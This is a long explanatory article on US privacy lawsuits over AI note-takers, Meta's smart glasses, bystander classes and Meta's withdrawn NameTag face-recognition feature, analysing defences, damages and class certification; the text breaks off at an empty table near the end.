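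At $5,000 per violation, Meta could owe up to $500 million for every 100,000 class members with one violation each. The IAPP expected Meta to appeal. Google's earlier settlement looks cheap by comparison. In October 2026 a judge said he would approve a $59.5 million settlement over the app's sharing of health data with Google, according to Law360's *Judge 'Put Off' By Atty Fee Bid In $59.5M Menstrual App Deal*. He cut the lawyers' $19 million fee request by 5%, complaining that they were "taking money out of consumers' pockets".

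Google went to trial in *Rodriguez v. Google* rather than settling. The jury awarded $425 million after finding that Google kept collecting data from people who had turned off tracking features in their accounts. Google collected the data through its software kit in other companies' apps. It planned to appeal, arguing that its privacy policy clearly disclosed the practice. The award is about six times what Google agreed to pay over Google Assistant, although the two cases involve different conduct and groups of users.

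Neither verdict concerned an AI product, but both are relevant to note-taker companies because each jury sided with people who were mistaken about where their data was going.

### Standing, consent and the customer's permission

The Ninth Circuit strengthened the standing defence in *Popa v. Microsoft*, a case about routine tracking of a website visitor. The court held that tracking is not a concrete injury if it collects nothing embarrassing, invasive or otherwise private. *The Collapse of Capability Theory*, an article in a University of Maine law journal, predicts that the ruling will undermine the capability test, arguing that the mere ability to misuse data harms nobody. The article counts more than a dozen suits over AI call centres filed after *Ambriz* survived a motion to dismiss.

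So far the prediction has come only partly true. In July 2026 a judge dismissed *Thele v. Google*, a suit over Gemini features that Google allegedly turned on by default in Gmail, Chat and Meet. The plaintiffs alleged that Gemini could read sensitive messages, but they did not identify any personal information it had accessed. In *Otter* and *Ambriz*, by contrast, the plaintiffs allege that the software captured their conversations, and the dispute over capability is about what the vendor could do with them afterwards. Lee accepted such a recording as an injury, as did the judge in *Lisota*, who compared secret listening to intrusion upon seclusion. *Popa* threatens suits about website clicks more than suits about speech.

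The judge in *Thele* also held that the plaintiffs could not seek an injunction because they could turn the features off themselves. A participant in someone else's meeting does not have that option. The plaintiffs have since amended their complaint.

As with BIPA claims, plaintiffs can avoid the federal standing test by suing in state court. In July 2026 a woman named Thompson sued SoundHound, alleging that its voice agent had answered and transcribed her call to a Chipotle restaurant. She filed in a California state court and made only state-law claims, probably to keep the case there, according to Bleicher and Landis.

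A privacy policy works best as a consent defence against people who have accepted it. In April 2026 a judge dismissed *Timothee v. Meta*, a suit over Meta's tracking software on food bank websites, partly because the plaintiffs had agreed to policies that described the practice, Inside Class Actions reports. Another judge dismissed a voiceprint suit against Meta on similar grounds. The defence failed in the Flo case because Meta's policy was too vague and Flo had promised not to share the data.

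The note-taker plaintiffs have defined their classes to avoid this defence. Brewer's proposed class excludes account holders and hosts who authorised the bot, and Cruz's excludes anyone who accepted Fireflies' terms. A privacy policy can also help plaintiffs. Thompson quotes SoundHound's policy to show that the company uses calls to improve its own services, which supports her claim that it is a third party. She adds that a warning that the call "will be recorded" did not tell callers about SoundHound.

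A vendor facing a federal wiretap claim can point to its customer's consent. The Granola plaintiff argues that consent is no defense because the recording violated CIPA, which would trigger the exception for recordings made to commit a crime or tort. Barnes & Thornburg doubts this will work, because the Ninth Circuit requires a wrongful purpose separate from the interception. Inside Class Actions' *Court Dismisses Federal Wiretap Claim Premised on Crime-Tort Exception* (2026) describes a March 2026 ruling in which a judge in Washington state dismissed a claim that a hospital network's website had shared health data with advertisers, despite the plaintiff's reliance on the exception. Yet Lee found the theory plausible against Otter, according to O'Connell. Training on the conversations may make the difference, because building a commercial product from them is a purpose beyond recording them.

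| Defence | Judges who accepted it | Judges who rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| No standing | *Timothee*, *Thele*, the California motor vehicle suit | Flo, *Lisota*, *Otter* |
| Consent through a policy | *Timothee*, the Meta voiceprint suit | Flo |
| A party to the conversation consented (federal claims only) | Flo, the Washington hospital suit | *Otter* |
| Ordinary course of business (federal claims only) | *Lisota* | None of these cases |
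| The vendor is only a tool (CIPA) | None of these cases | *Ambriz* (2025), *Taylor*, Invoca, *Otter* |

The table shows that the federal defences can defeat claims even when someone secretly recorded a call, while the defence that matters most to a note-taker in California has done badly at the early stage. The table does not measure how often each defence wins, because law firms choose which rulings to write about and many plaintiffs can amend their complaints. Legislators seem unlikely to protect these companies soon, since the bill described in Duane Morris' *Pixel Tracking Lawsuits Under CIPA Restricted by Passage of California SB 690* limits private suits under a different section of CIPA.

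### Settings that already exist

No published account of the three note-taker suits up to October 2026 reports a settlement or court order that changes a product. Otter and Granola could do much of what the plaintiffs want by making existing options the default. Otter can already notify participants in advance, and Granola can already post a message or show a watermark. The change would be small for Otter but would hurt Granola's business, because Granola promotes its product as giving no notice.

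Pressure may come sooner from business customers. O'Connell, who advises wealth management firms, warns that clients could sue a firm directly if its adviser records a meeting without telling them. Bloomberg Government's *AI Notetaking Poses Wiretapping, Discovery, and Ethical Pitfalls* adds that a vendor's right to mine meeting data could make its customers liable too. Barnes & Thornburg advises companies to list the note-takers their staff use, block unauthorised ones and check whether vendors train their models on meetings.

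A large customer can refuse to buy a note-taker unless the vendor turns off training and turns on notices, and it has reason to insist because it could be sued too. A person on the other end of a call has no such bargaining power. Makers of smart glasses and pendants face less pressure from customers because they sell mostly to individuals, who rarely have lawyers to warn them about the legal risks.

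## Meta's AI glasses: wearers and bystanders sue

Buyers of Meta's glasses began suing the company in March 2026, within days of a Swedish newspaper investigation into who watches footage from the glasses. At first the suits mainly accused Meta of misleading its customers. Since August 31 they have also covered bystanders who never bought the glasses. The bystanders have some stronger legal arguments than the wearers, but they are much harder to organise into a class.

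### What the workers in Kenya described

Reporters for Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten interviewed workers at Sama, an outsourcing company in Kenya that labelled data for Meta, marking what pictures and recordings contained so that an AI model could learn from them. According to Hong (2026), in *‘Feeding the beast’*, the workers described footage of people undressing and using the toilet, intimate activity, and financial information. The plaintiffs in the first lawsuit say that some workers saw identifiable faces despite Meta's filtering.

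Some people in the footage were not wearing the glasses. The complaint in *Stearns v Meta, Samasource and Luxottica* (2026) repeats one worker's account of a man who took his glasses off and left them on a table. Barnes & Thornburg describe a pair on a bedside table that kept filming the wearer's partner. TechSpot's *Meta's smart glasses were recording conversations without the wake phrase, company admits* (2026) reports that the workers had studied hours of footage from the "live AI" feature. A live AI session runs until the wearer ends it, so glasses that nobody was wearing could have kept sending pictures to Meta.

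The workers also told reporters that they felt unable to object. "If you start asking questions, you are gone," one said. Another thought that if users knew how much data Meta collected, "no one would dare to use the glasses". The plaintiff's lawyers quote this second worker in *Canady v Meta and Luxottica* (2026).

A Meta spokesperson told Engadget that contractors might see data from the glasses, but that photos and videos stay on the user's device "unless users choose to share media they've captured with Meta or others". Futurism objected that nobody can use the AI features without allowing human review. Both statements can be true, because Meta counts asking its AI a question as sharing, but not keeping a video in the gallery.

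In April 2025, Meta reduced wearers' options for keeping recordings from the company. It told them that AI features using the camera would stay on unless they turned off the "Hey Meta" wake phrase, and it removed the setting that had let them refuse storage of their voice recordings.

### From two buyers to a bystander class

The first suit, *Bartone v. Meta*, was filed in federal court in San Francisco on March 4, 2026. MediaLaws' *Designed for Privacy?* reports that the two original plaintiffs, Gina Bartone of New Jersey and Mateo Canu of Los Angeles, said they bought the glasses because of Meta's privacy assurances. They also sued Luxottica, the eyewear company that makes the glasses with Meta. At least five more federal class actions followed by March 16, and by March 26 *Bartone* had 19 named plaintiffs.

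The early complaints differed mainly in their defendants and the laws they used. The plaintiffs in *Stearns* and in *Beltran et al v. Meta Platforms Inc.* (2026) sued Sama as well as Meta and Luxottica. The lawyers in *Levian v Meta and Luxottica* (2026) alleged in mid-March that the glasses captured bystanders' images and voices, five months before anyone proposed a bystander class in *Bartone*.

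The court consolidated the litigation under Judge Edward Chen. On July 17 he approved three lawyers to lead it for the plaintiffs, according to Swift's *US litigation over privacy of Meta AI glasses gets lead plaintiff counsel* (2026). They are from Cotchett, Pitre & McCarthy, Ahdoot & Wolfson, and Clarkson Law Firm, which had filed *Bartone*. Daily Journal's *Chen taps Cotchett team to lead Meta AI glasses privacy class action* (2026) also reported the choice.

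On August 31 these lawyers filed an amended complaint that added people whom the glasses had recorded without their knowledge. Clarkson told Fortune that many such people had contacted the firm. Meta replied, "We disagree with these allegations and will fight them." It added that it reviews data from its AI service the same way many other companies do.

In the decisions reported by early December 2026, no court has ruled on any of the claims. The latest is the ruling on lead counsel, so everything the plaintiffs say about Meta's conduct remains an allegation.

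### The advertising claim

Buyers say they paid too much because Meta advertised the glasses as "designed for privacy, controlled by you". Their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) says Meta also promised on its website, "You're in control of your data and content." Under California's consumer laws, the buyers have to show that the advertising would probably mislead a reasonable buyer, that they relied on it, and that they lost money as a result.

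The claim depends on Meta's use of privacy as a main selling point, which Swift notes is unusual for the company. The plaintiffs say the strategy worked, citing 2025 sales that were three times those of 2024. That is weak evidence that buyers cared about the slogan, since Fortune (2026) reports that Meta also introduced four new models that year.

Meta's best defense is that it disclosed the human review. Fortune reported in March that Meta's terms say it reviews people's interactions with its AI, and that this review "can be automated or manual". Meta can also argue that "designed for privacy" is too vague to be false. The plaintiffs in *Kimber v Meta and Luxottica* (2026) reply that Meta's privacy assurances created a duty to tell buyers about the reviewers. A seller that says nothing about privacy may have no duty to raise it, but one that advertises privacy must not leave out facts that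 would make its claims misleading.

Meta's promise of control is probably harder to defend than its promise of privacy. "Designed for privacy" is open to interpretation, but an American wearer who cannot refuse the storage of voice recordings has less control than the slogan suggests. Anyone who bought the glasses before April 2025 could add that Meta removed the option to refuse after the sale.

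Amazon defeated a similar claim in *Garner* because the Alexa plaintiffs could not show that they had read the misleading statements or that anyone had listened to their accidental recordings. The *Bartone* lawyers have tried to avoid both problems by alleging that each buyer saw and relied on the advertising, and that the injury occurred when they overpaid for the glasses, whether or not anyone in Kenya watched the footage. But the complaint's paragraphs about Bartone and Canu are almost identical, although she bought her glasses on Meta's website and he bought his at a Sunglass Hut shop. Each will have to explain under oath which advertisement they saw.

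The plaintiff in *Koshari v. Meta* (2026), a Florida resident, received his glasses as a gift in about April 2025, so he can hardly claim that he overpaid. The amended *Bartone* complaint of March separates purchasers, who sue over the advertising, from users like him, who sue over the handling of their recordings.

Even a complete victory on advertising might not change the product. Meta could remove the slogan and describe the human review on the box, which would do nothing for bystanders, and continue to send recordings to contractors.

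### The wiretap claim

The *Canady* plaintiff sued under the federal Wiretap Act and CIPA, among other laws. These claims are difficult for wearers because a question to the glasses is a message to Meta. Judge Lasnik treated a command to Alexa as consent to recording, and Meta will argue that anyone who asks "Hey Meta, what am I looking at?" has also consented.

Wearers can reply that they agreed to let a computer answer them, not to let a stranger in another country watch. This argument is stronger for sound than for pictures, because wiretap laws protect communications and are hard to apply to the most disturbing footage, such as a silent video of someone undressing. The transfer of that video to Meta is an electronic communication, but Meta is a party to it as the recipient.

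A bystander who was talking has a better case, at least in California, where the wearer's consent alone is not enough to record a confidential conversation. Meta could argue that the wearer did the recording and that Meta's service was only a tool, as Google argued in *Ambriz*. But Google disputed that it used the calls for its own purposes, whereas Meta says it may review AI recordings to improve its products. Meta could therefore count as a third party whether a court considers what a company is able to do with a conversation or what it actually does.

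Meta's better defence against bystanders is that it did not know they hadn't consented. In January 2026 a judge dismissed a suit over data that Meta had collected through other companies' apps, because the plaintiffs had not plausibly alleged that Meta knew it lacked users' permission, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Prevails in Dismissal of Third-Party App Data Class Action* (2026). That case involved a different California law, but section 632 also requires intent. Meta tells wearers to get consent from the people around them and could argue that it assumed wearers did so. That assumption is hard to believe when the microphone picks up a whole restaurant, but more plausible for a conversation between two friends.

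### Intrusion and the defective product

Intrusion upon seclusion covers pictures as well as speech, so it suits the footage from bedrooms and bathrooms. The plaintiff must prove that the intrusion was intentional and that a reasonable person would find it highly offensive. Meta has compared its practices with those of "many other companies", which suggests it could argue that reviewing data to improve a product is ordinary business. Many jurors might accept that argument for a photo of a menu, but few would for a video from a bathroom.

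The larger problem is proving that Meta intruded on these particular plaintiffs. Bartone alleges "on information and belief" that Sama's workers received private footage from her glasses, meaning she infers it without direct knowledge. The Swedish reports make it plausible that workers saw some wearers, but not that they saw her. Lia (2026) points out that since *Popa*, the Ninth Circuit's ruling on website tracking, courts in California have expected plaintiffs to describe the sensitive information a company obtained. Bartone's lawyers may need Meta's records to do that, and Meta has an incentive to seek dismissal before it has to hand them over.

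The partner in the bedside video would have a much stronger intrusion claim than any passer-by. She was at home, she had not asked the glasses anything, and a worker apparently saw her. Someone on a crowded street has little seclusion to lose, though they lose more when a company permanently stores footage of them than when a stranger glances at them.

Product liability is the least familiar of the four theories in a privacy case. The *Bartone* plaintiffs call the glasses "an unreasonably dangerous product" because the devices send intimate recordings to poorly supervised contractors, which exposes people to identity theft, extortion and kidnapping. To win a defective design claim, a plaintiff usually has to show that the design caused an injury. Meta can answer that these are only risks, that nobody suffered a physical injury, and that the hardware worked as intended.

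Bystanders could gain the most from this theory, if a court accepts it. California has let bystanders sue over injuries from defective products since the 1960s, and a manufacturer cannot defeat such a claim by pointing to its contract with the buyer. Under one test, a design is defective if its benefits do not outweigh its dangers, given the safer alternatives. The plaintiffs could cite Meta's live captions as a safer alternative, since the glasses and phone process them without sending the audio elsewhere. Meta would reply that a pair of glasses cannot run a large AI model. But Meta could still blur faces before a picture leaves the phone, or keep live AI footage away from human reviewers.

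The theory could also affect who pays. Sellers (2026) notes in *New Meta smart glasses class action could test where privacy claims land* that insurers are narrowing their cover for data gathering and generative AI. A company insured against harm from defective products may want its insurer to treat a privacy claim as a product defect claim. Meta can afford to pay without insurance, but a large uninsured claim might bankrupt the maker of an AI pendant.

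Liability for the same conduct differs greatly under the four theories. Suppose 500,000 Californians each bought a pair for $299, the starting price of the frames Meta introduced in June, and each pair recorded one confidential conversation with one other person.

| Claim | Who could sue | Sum each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising, if privacy was worth 10% of the price | Buyers | About $30 | $15 million |
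| Advertising, full refund | Buyers | $299 | $150 million |
| CIPA, one violation each | Wearers | $5,000 | $2.5 billion |
| CIPA, one violation each | Bystanders | $5,000 | $2.5 billion |
| Intrusion or product defect | Anyone harmed | A jury decides | Unknown |

A 1% chance of losing the bystanders' wiretap claim would have an expected cost of $25 million, more than the cost of certain defeat on the 10% price claim. The bystander amendment could therefore affect a settlement even if Meta's lawyers think the amendment will probably fail.

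### Why bystanders stand outside the contract

Meta relies on its terms to show that wearers consented, but wearers can also sue if Meta breaks those terms. In *Tim Burman vs Meta Platforms* (2026), the plaintiff sued in a California state court for breach of contract, intrusion and violation of CIPA.

Bystanders have not accepted Meta's terms, so neither side can enforce them against the other. Meta can still argue that bystanders consented by their behaviour, for example by continuing to talk after noticing the recording light. The *Bartone* lawyers anticipated this in the August complaint, arguing that even someone who agrees to be recorded has not agreed to the "mass amalgamation of their data when the Glasses are in AI mode", because nobody has told bystanders about it.

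The argument separates consent to a friend's recording from consent to a company's use of it, and the judge in the Flo case accepted a similar distinction. The argument would be less persuasive for a bystander who also owns the glasses and knows how they work. Meta will be able to raise that objection more often as more people buy them.

### How anyone could find the bystanders

Meta may have pictures of bystanders, but usually no names to go with the faces. The court could use several methods to decide who belongs in the class, and all of them have drawbacks.

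- **Matching faces.** Meta could search the footage with face recognition and compare the results with photos on its social networks. It would then be making faceprints without consent, the very conduct that cost Facebook $650 million in Illinois.
- **Sworn claims.** Bystanders could swear that the glasses had recorded them, as Siri users did about their own devices. But most bystanders do not know that a stranger's glasses recorded them.
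- **The wearer's contacts.** Wearers could identify partners, relatives and friends who appear in their recordings. This would work well for households and badly for passers-by, and it would require wearers to review old footage of other people.
- **Sama's files.** The contractor's records might show which clips workers labelled. If Meta's blurring worked, nobody could recognise the people in them. If it failed, the class would be easier to find and its claims would be stronger.

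The lawyers do not necessarily have to solve this before Chen certifies a class. In *Briseno v. ConAgra* (2017), a case about cooking oil labels, the Ninth Circuit held that plaintiffs did not have to prove in advance that class members could be easily identified. Shoppers rarely keep receipts for cooking oil either. But every shopper had bought a bottle with much the same label, while the bystanders' circumstances vary, from whispering in a kitchen to shouting in a stadium. Chen would have to decide whether the questions the bystanders share outweigh these differences.

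The class definition could cause problems even earlier. Lia reports that in *Timothee v. Meta*, the food bank case, the judge rejected the proposed class because its definition did not match the alleged harm. A class of everyone Meta's glasses have filmed would include millions of people in holiday videos that Meta never received. A class of people whose images reached Meta through an AI feature would match the harm better, though most members could not tell whether they belonged to it.

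The bystanders could fail at class certification, as the Alexa household members did. People without Facebook accounts are also pursuing a class action over Meta's tracking tool on healthcare websites, and they filed a third amended complaint in August, according to MLex's *Non-users suing Meta over healthcare Pixel tracking file third amended complaint* (2026). Their case may show whether a court will certify a class of people who never signed up with Meta, although a website visit leaves better records than walking past someone wearing the glasses.

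The bystanders might do better to ask for an injunction than for money. A court can certify a class for an injunction without identifying each member, because there is no money to distribute. Bartone alleges that she would like to buy the glasses again if Meta kept its promises. Her lawyers probably included this because plaintiffs who seek an injunction have to show a risk of future harm. A bystander in a city full of smart glasses can describe that risk more naturally. An injunction could limit what Meta does with bystanders' images, but it would carry no statutory damages, so the lawyers would have less reason to fight for it.

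### The 230-page complaint reported in September

In September several outlets reported that more than 70 people had sued Meta. The News International's *Meta faces lawsuit over Ray-Ban glasses and privacy concerns* (2026) described a 230-page complaint in a federal court in northern California, filed for people who had bought the glasses and people the glasses had recorded. The plaintiffs accuse Meta of fraud and false advertising, and want the court to stop it from adding biometric tools to the glasses. Meta was exploring NameTag, a feature for identifying people, at the time.

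This is probably the amended *Bartone* complaint, not a separate suit. Law360's *Meta AI Glasses Privacy Suit Expands To Add Bystander Class* describes "dozens of consumers" joining forces and adding claims for bystanders, which matches the September reports. The court and main allegations are also the same. Reporters could easily have mistaken the amendment for a new case. Fortune called it a "new lawsuit" on September 4 while explaining that it amended the one from March.

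Some doubt remains about whether the 70 plaintiffs filed separately from *Bartone*, because the September reports give no case number and appeared more than two weeks after the amendment. MediaPost's *Lawsuits Mount Over Meta's Smart Glasses* (2026), which took the figure of 70 from The Los Angeles Times, refers to "a handful of lawsuits" without distinguishing between them. If the plaintiffs did file separately, Chen would probably end up with both cases because they would overlap so heavily.

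### *Subia*: recording without the wake phrase

In October 2026 a user of Meta's glasses wrote on Reddit that the glasses had saved conversations with other people when nobody had said "Hey Meta". According to TechSpot, the recordings and transcripts appeared in the Meta AI app, and the setting that allows responses without the wake phrase was off. The user saw the same behaviour on three pairs after a firmware update, and other owners reported it too. Meta's support staff suggested turning off microphone and camera permissions, which would have disabled much of what the glasses are for. Meta later told Android Authority, "This issue has been resolved," but did not explain the cause.

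On October 19 a California man named Subia sued Meta in the same federal court. He had bought his glasses at a LensCrafters shop in Sacramento in January and wore them daily, according to *Meta AI Glasses Lawsuit* (Levine, 2026). He alleges that they recorded private conversations with relatives, doctors and financial institutions, in person and by phone, and that the conversations now appear in his Voice Activity Log. He seeks $5,000 per violation under CIPA for Californians who bought the glasses and had the same experience. Meta had not responded in court by November 27.

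This suit is easier to run as a class action than the Alexa household members' claims, where nobody could count the recordings. Meta's log holds the recordings under the account of the person suing, so a court could count them without relying on anyone's memory of a conversation.

Consent is a bigger problem for Subia. It defeated the wiretap claims of registered Alexa users, and Meta's voice notice also discloses accidental recording. Subia can reply that he expected an occasional misheard word, not a fault that recorded ordinary conversations, and that Meta advertised the glasses as "active on your command only". A judge might accept that consent to occasional errors does not cover a defective update.

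Meta can also argue that the fault was an accident, while CIPA punishes intentional recording. Amazon's known error rate raised the same issue in *Garner*, but a sudden fault in an update is easier to call an accident than a failure rate that a company has measured for years. Whether the recording counts as intentional may depend on when Meta learned of the fault and how long it took to fix it. Subia's lawyers do not yet know the cause of the fault.

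The people Subia was talking to have a better claim, because they never accepted Meta's terms. They could sue under section 632, or under section 632.7 for mobile calls. Yet his proposed class covers only buyers, probably because lawyers can find buyers through their accounts and logs. In this case buyers and the people they talk to could have worked together, since he knows which doctor he was speaking to.

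### What has changed in the glasses

Meta has changed its product range and software several times since the first lawsuits, but none of the reports on these changes attributes any of them to the litigation.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Reported reason |
|---|---|---|
| June | Three new frames in 26 styles | Growing demand |
| July | Camera on second-generation glasses to shut off if someone tampers with the recording light | Covert recording |
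| Late September or October | Model without a camera goes on sale | None given |
| October | Fix for recording without the wake phrase | Complaints from users |

The July update, which Fortune (2026) reported, deals with wearers who hide that they are filming. It does not change what Meta does with the recordings, the main subject of *Bartone*. The October fix came before Subia sued, although the Reddit user had already mentioned consulting a lawyer about a class action. Public complaints are enough to explain the fix, as with the voice assistants in 2019.

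The model without a camera looks more like a response to the suits. MediaPost mentions Meta's plan for it and the lawsuits in the same sentence, but does not report that the suits led to the plan. Levine writes that an audio-only version had been on sale for less than a month when Subia sued. Removing the camera would prevent another bedroom video and probably reassure people nearby. It might also make the glasses cheaper and lighter, so Meta had commercial reasons to try it.

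Statutory damages alone would give a maker more reason to remove the microphone than the camera. CIPA sets damages of $5,000 per violation for recorded speech, while ordinary images carry no fixed sum unless a company extracts a faceprint. But without a microphone, the wearer couldn't talk to the AI. The audio-only model keeps the microphone and therefore the larger liability, and Subia's lawyers have defined the product broadly enough to include that model.

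Meta has not announced any change to the practice that started the litigation, and in September it still said that it may review what people share with its AI. Sales of the glasses have grown far beyond the likely cost of a settlement on the scale of earlier voice assistant cases. Subia's lawyers say that Meta sold more than seven million pairs with cameras in the past year. At $299 each, that would be about $2.1 billion in sales, or 22 times what Apple paid to settle the Siri case.

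## Face and voice recognition withheld, removed or sold elsewhere

Meta kept its human review in 2026, but in June it deleted an unreleased face recognition system called NameTag from the app that works with its glasses. Other companies sell face recognition in most of the United States but not in the places with the strictest laws. A missing feature can be better evidence of a law's influence than a settlement, because a company that takes the threat of damages seriously may never launch the feature and so never be sued. But a missing feature is harder to interpret, because companies rarely explain why they did not sell something.

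### NameTag from memo to deletion

The New York Times first reported on February 13, 2026 that Meta wanted to add face recognition to its smart glasses as soon as that year, citing four people involved in the plans (syndicated in Oman Observer as *Meta to add facial recognition technology to its smart glasses*, 2026). Meta had considered doing so for its first Ray-Ban glasses in 2021, the year it shut down photo tagging on Facebook, but dropped the idea over technical problems and ethical concerns.

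In a memo from May 2025, the Meta division that makes the glasses planned to offer NameTag first to people attending a conference for the blind and then to the general public. The division planned to launch in a "dynamic political environment", when it expected the civil society groups most likely to attack Meta to be busy with other matters.

On the day of the report, EPIC (2026) asked the FTC to stop the feature, warning of stalking, blackmail of hospital patients and exposure of protesters. It added that even if the glasses named only a wearer's friends, Meta could use the scans to track people who had never opened an account. EPIC also argued that the feature would breach the FTC's order against misrepresenting how Meta protects personal data. That argument was premature, because whether Meta misled anyone would depend on what it told people at launch.

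On March 31, EPIC and 63 other groups, organised by the Consumer Federation of America, wrote to Meta, its eyewear partner EssilorLuxottica, the White House, the FTC and several state attorneys general. According to EPIC, more than 70 groups led by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) urged Meta on April 13 to halt the plan and publicly disavow it. Three senators also asked Meta for information.

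Meta kept developing NameTag. On June 4, the technology magazine WIRED reported that much of it was already in Meta AI, the companion app for the glasses, on more than 50 million phones. Some of the code had been there since January, before the Times report, and the core components were in place by May, after both letters. Customers could not turn NameTag on, but a researcher known as Buchodi, working at WIRED's request, got it to recognise a photograph of the philosopher Michel Foucault.

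Meta had also licensed software from Rank One Computing, a company that earns about 80% of its revenue from government clients. The licence allowed up to 10 million face templates, according to WIRED's *Meta Tapped a Pentagon Supplier to Prototype Face Recognition for Its Glasses*, but that limit is not evidence that Meta made any templates with the software.

On June 5, Meta released a version of the app without the face recognition code, but it did not give up the plan. The few traces left included a debug label and a dead link to a recognised person's profile. Andy Stone, Meta's vice president of communications, had dismissed WIRED's story on X, writing, "The feature doesn't exist!" A month later Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, described on a podcast how it would work and said it "would be a great feature". Meta denied any contradiction, saying it was only exploring the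 idea. The Rank One licence was still active when WIRED reported on it in June.

### How the phone would have matched a face

WIRED worked out the process from the code:

1. The glasses take a picture, and the app finds a face in it.
2. The app converts the face into a faceprint.
3. It compares that faceprint with a database of faceprints on the wearer's phone, which Meta's servers would supply.
4. If it finds a match, it shows the wearer a "Person recognized" alert.
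5. If it finds none, it crops the picture and saves it on the phone, with its faceprint, for later processing.

It is uncertain whose faceprints the database would contain. The Times reported that Meta was considering including people connected to the wearer on a Meta platform, as well as strangers with a public account on a site such as Instagram. Two people familiar with the plans said the glasses would not let a wearer look up just anyone. Bosworth described a narrower database, limited to people the wearer had met with the glasses on, who had introduced themselves or whom the wearer had asked the glasses to remember. The phone could build that database by itself, yet the app was set up to receive one from Meta. The code therefore fits the plans reported by the Times better, although Meta might instead have wanted to copy a wearer's list from an old phone to a new one.

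Every version of the app, like opt-in photo tagging, has to scan strangers' faces to find the people it can recognize. Facebook said it deleted the strangers' face signatures, but the NameTag code included a folder for storing them. A wearer riding a train in Chicago could have collected the faceprints of the other passengers.

### Whether an unreleased feature can break BIPA

BIPA regulates what a company does with biometric data, whether or not the company has a product to sell. Dormant code that hasn't scanned anyone has collected no biometric data, so putting NameTag on 50 million phones was probably not a violation in itself.

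But Meta may have needed real faces before any launch, to train the software, test it, or fill the database. If it computed faceprints of people in Illinois for any of these purposes without a written release, it broke the law when it did so, and cancelling the feature would not undo the violation. Meta declined to tell WIRED whether it had already created the database.

A suit filed in federal court in Chicago on September 4, 2026 alleges that Meta used photos uploaded to Facebook and Instagram to train and test NameTag, and extracted biometric identifiers from them without notice or consent, according to Wexler Boley & Elgersma (2026), the law firm that brought the case. The plaintiffs are Francisco Alvarez of Illinois, Jeremy Wahl of California and a child of each. The photos allegedly included people who did not use Meta's services, Sumsub's *Meta Faces Lawsuit Over Alleged Biometric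 Data Collection* (2026) notes. The families want an injunction and BIPA's $1,000 or $5,000 per violation. Meta called the suit "without merit" and said it had been open about how it uses people's information to build AI, AV Club's *More parents sue Meta over how it treats their children* reported.

The plaintiffs' main difficulty will be proving which photos Meta used to develop NameTag, because the app's code shows only how it compared faces. Meta may not have needed new photos, since it kept DeepFace, its older face recognition model, when it shut down photo tagging, and it had licensed Rank One's software. Only Meta's internal records can settle the question, and the plaintiffs will probably not see many of them unless the case survives a motion to dismiss.

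The proposed classes are also broad. The Illinois class would cover people in the state whose images were on Meta's platforms or in prompts to its generative AI models since September 4, 2021, matching the five years Illinois allows for BIPA claims. Judge Donato refused a similarly broad class in the photo-tagging case. A class as large as the one he did certify would again mean minimum damages of $6.9 billion.

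The plaintiffs also argue that Emu and Muse Image, Meta's image-generating models, keep identifying information about the faces in their training photos in their mathematical representations. This would be a large extension of BIPA, which covers scans of face geometry and information used to identify a person. A model that can draw a face resembling Alvarez's has not necessarily scanned his, and nobody is using it to work out who he is. If a court accepted the argument, almost every company that trains an image model on photos of people would face legal risk in Illinois.

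If Meta launched NameTag, it would probably argue that it does not possess faceprints stored on a wearer's phone. WIRED lists three rulings on that argument. In *Barnett*, the Illinois appellate court accepted it for Apple's Face ID, and in 2024 a federal judge accepted it for Samsung's photo app because Samsung never received the face data. But in 2021 another federal judge let a suit over Apple's Photos app proceed, reasoning that Apple could possess data on its customers' devices without exclusive control of it. A judge certified that case as a class action in June 2026, and several motions are pending.

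The Photos case is the closest comparison because the app sorts pictures by the faces of whoever appears in them, much as NameTag would have used the faces of people in front of the wearer. Face ID, by contrast, scans the phone's owner.

WIRED concludes that control has been the deciding issue in these cases, meaning whether the feature is optional, whether users can turn it off, and whether the company could ever reach the data. NameTag looks weaker than either Apple product on this test. Meta's own servers would have supplied the database, the person being scanned would have had no setting to turn off, and Meta would not tell WIRED whether strangers' saved faces might later be sent to its servers. Meta's repeated assurances that it is not building a central database do not answer the question about control.

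### Why Meta deleted the code

Press coverage is the best explanation for when Meta removed the code, which had been in the app for about five months and was gone the day after WIRED described it. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* that Meta denied the timing was related. Meta did not reply when WIRED asked whether it had planned the change earlier. WIRED had sent Meta ten questions before publishing, so the company knew a story was coming. The one-day removal, though fast for an app used on tens of millions of phones, is therefore weak evidence that the change was already planned.

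The digital rights group EFF called the deletion a victory and attributed it to public outcry (Quintin and Alajaji, 2026, *Meta Strips Facial Recognition Code From Smart Glasses App After Public Outcry*). The campaigners deserve some of the credit, though less than this suggests. Two letters from dozens of organisations did not stop Meta adding to NameTag that spring, but WIRED's proof that the system was already on people's phones did. By then the groups had spent four months explaining why the idea was dangerous, which probably made the discovery more embarrassing for Meta.

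Liability does not explain well why Meta deleted the code when it did. BIPA did not change between June 4 and June 5, and nobody had yet sued over NameTag. Deleting the code could not undo any violation Meta had already committed in developing it. At most, Meta's lawyers may have disliked leaving the code in an app connected to glasses that were already the subject of several class actions.

But liability may explain why NameTag worked as it did, and why Meta had not launched it. Bosworth mentioned the Illinois and Texas laws on the podcast, and WIRED suggests that Meta may have put the matching on the phone so that it could claim to comply with them. Engineers might have chosen that design anyway, since it is faster and saves server costs. Still, Meta knew that lawsuits under such laws could be expensive. It had paid $650 million and $1.4 billion over photo tagging, and $68.5 million in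 2023 over Instagram, according to Loevy's *Meta BIPA Complaint* (2026), which opened another Illinois suit against the company.

The FTC's order, which requires a privacy review of every new product, seems to have restrained Meta less. Meta relaxed its review process in January 2025. In a recording obtained by the Times, a director of risk review for the glasses division told employees that the changes would "push the bounds" of the order. The Times also reported that staff who worked on the reviews had asked whether Meta would still be complying with it.

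The passage the Times quoted from the memo is about avoiding critics, and a launch timed to catch them off guard would not have reduced damages under BIPA. That suggests Meta thought it either had an answer to the legal problem or could confine it to a few states.

### Features that stop at a state line

Amazon launched Familiar Faces, a feature of its Ring doorbells and security cameras, in the United States in December 2025. Reports at the time said it was unavailable in Illinois, Texas, and Portland, Oregon. The owner names people who often come to the door, and the camera then sends alerts such as "Mom at front door". The owner has to turn the feature on, but visitors do not have to consent. As with NameTag, the software must scan every visitor to find the few it knows. Google's Nest cameras have similar alerts, which are reportedly unavailable in Illinois.

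| Place | Who can sue | Sum set by law | Features withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
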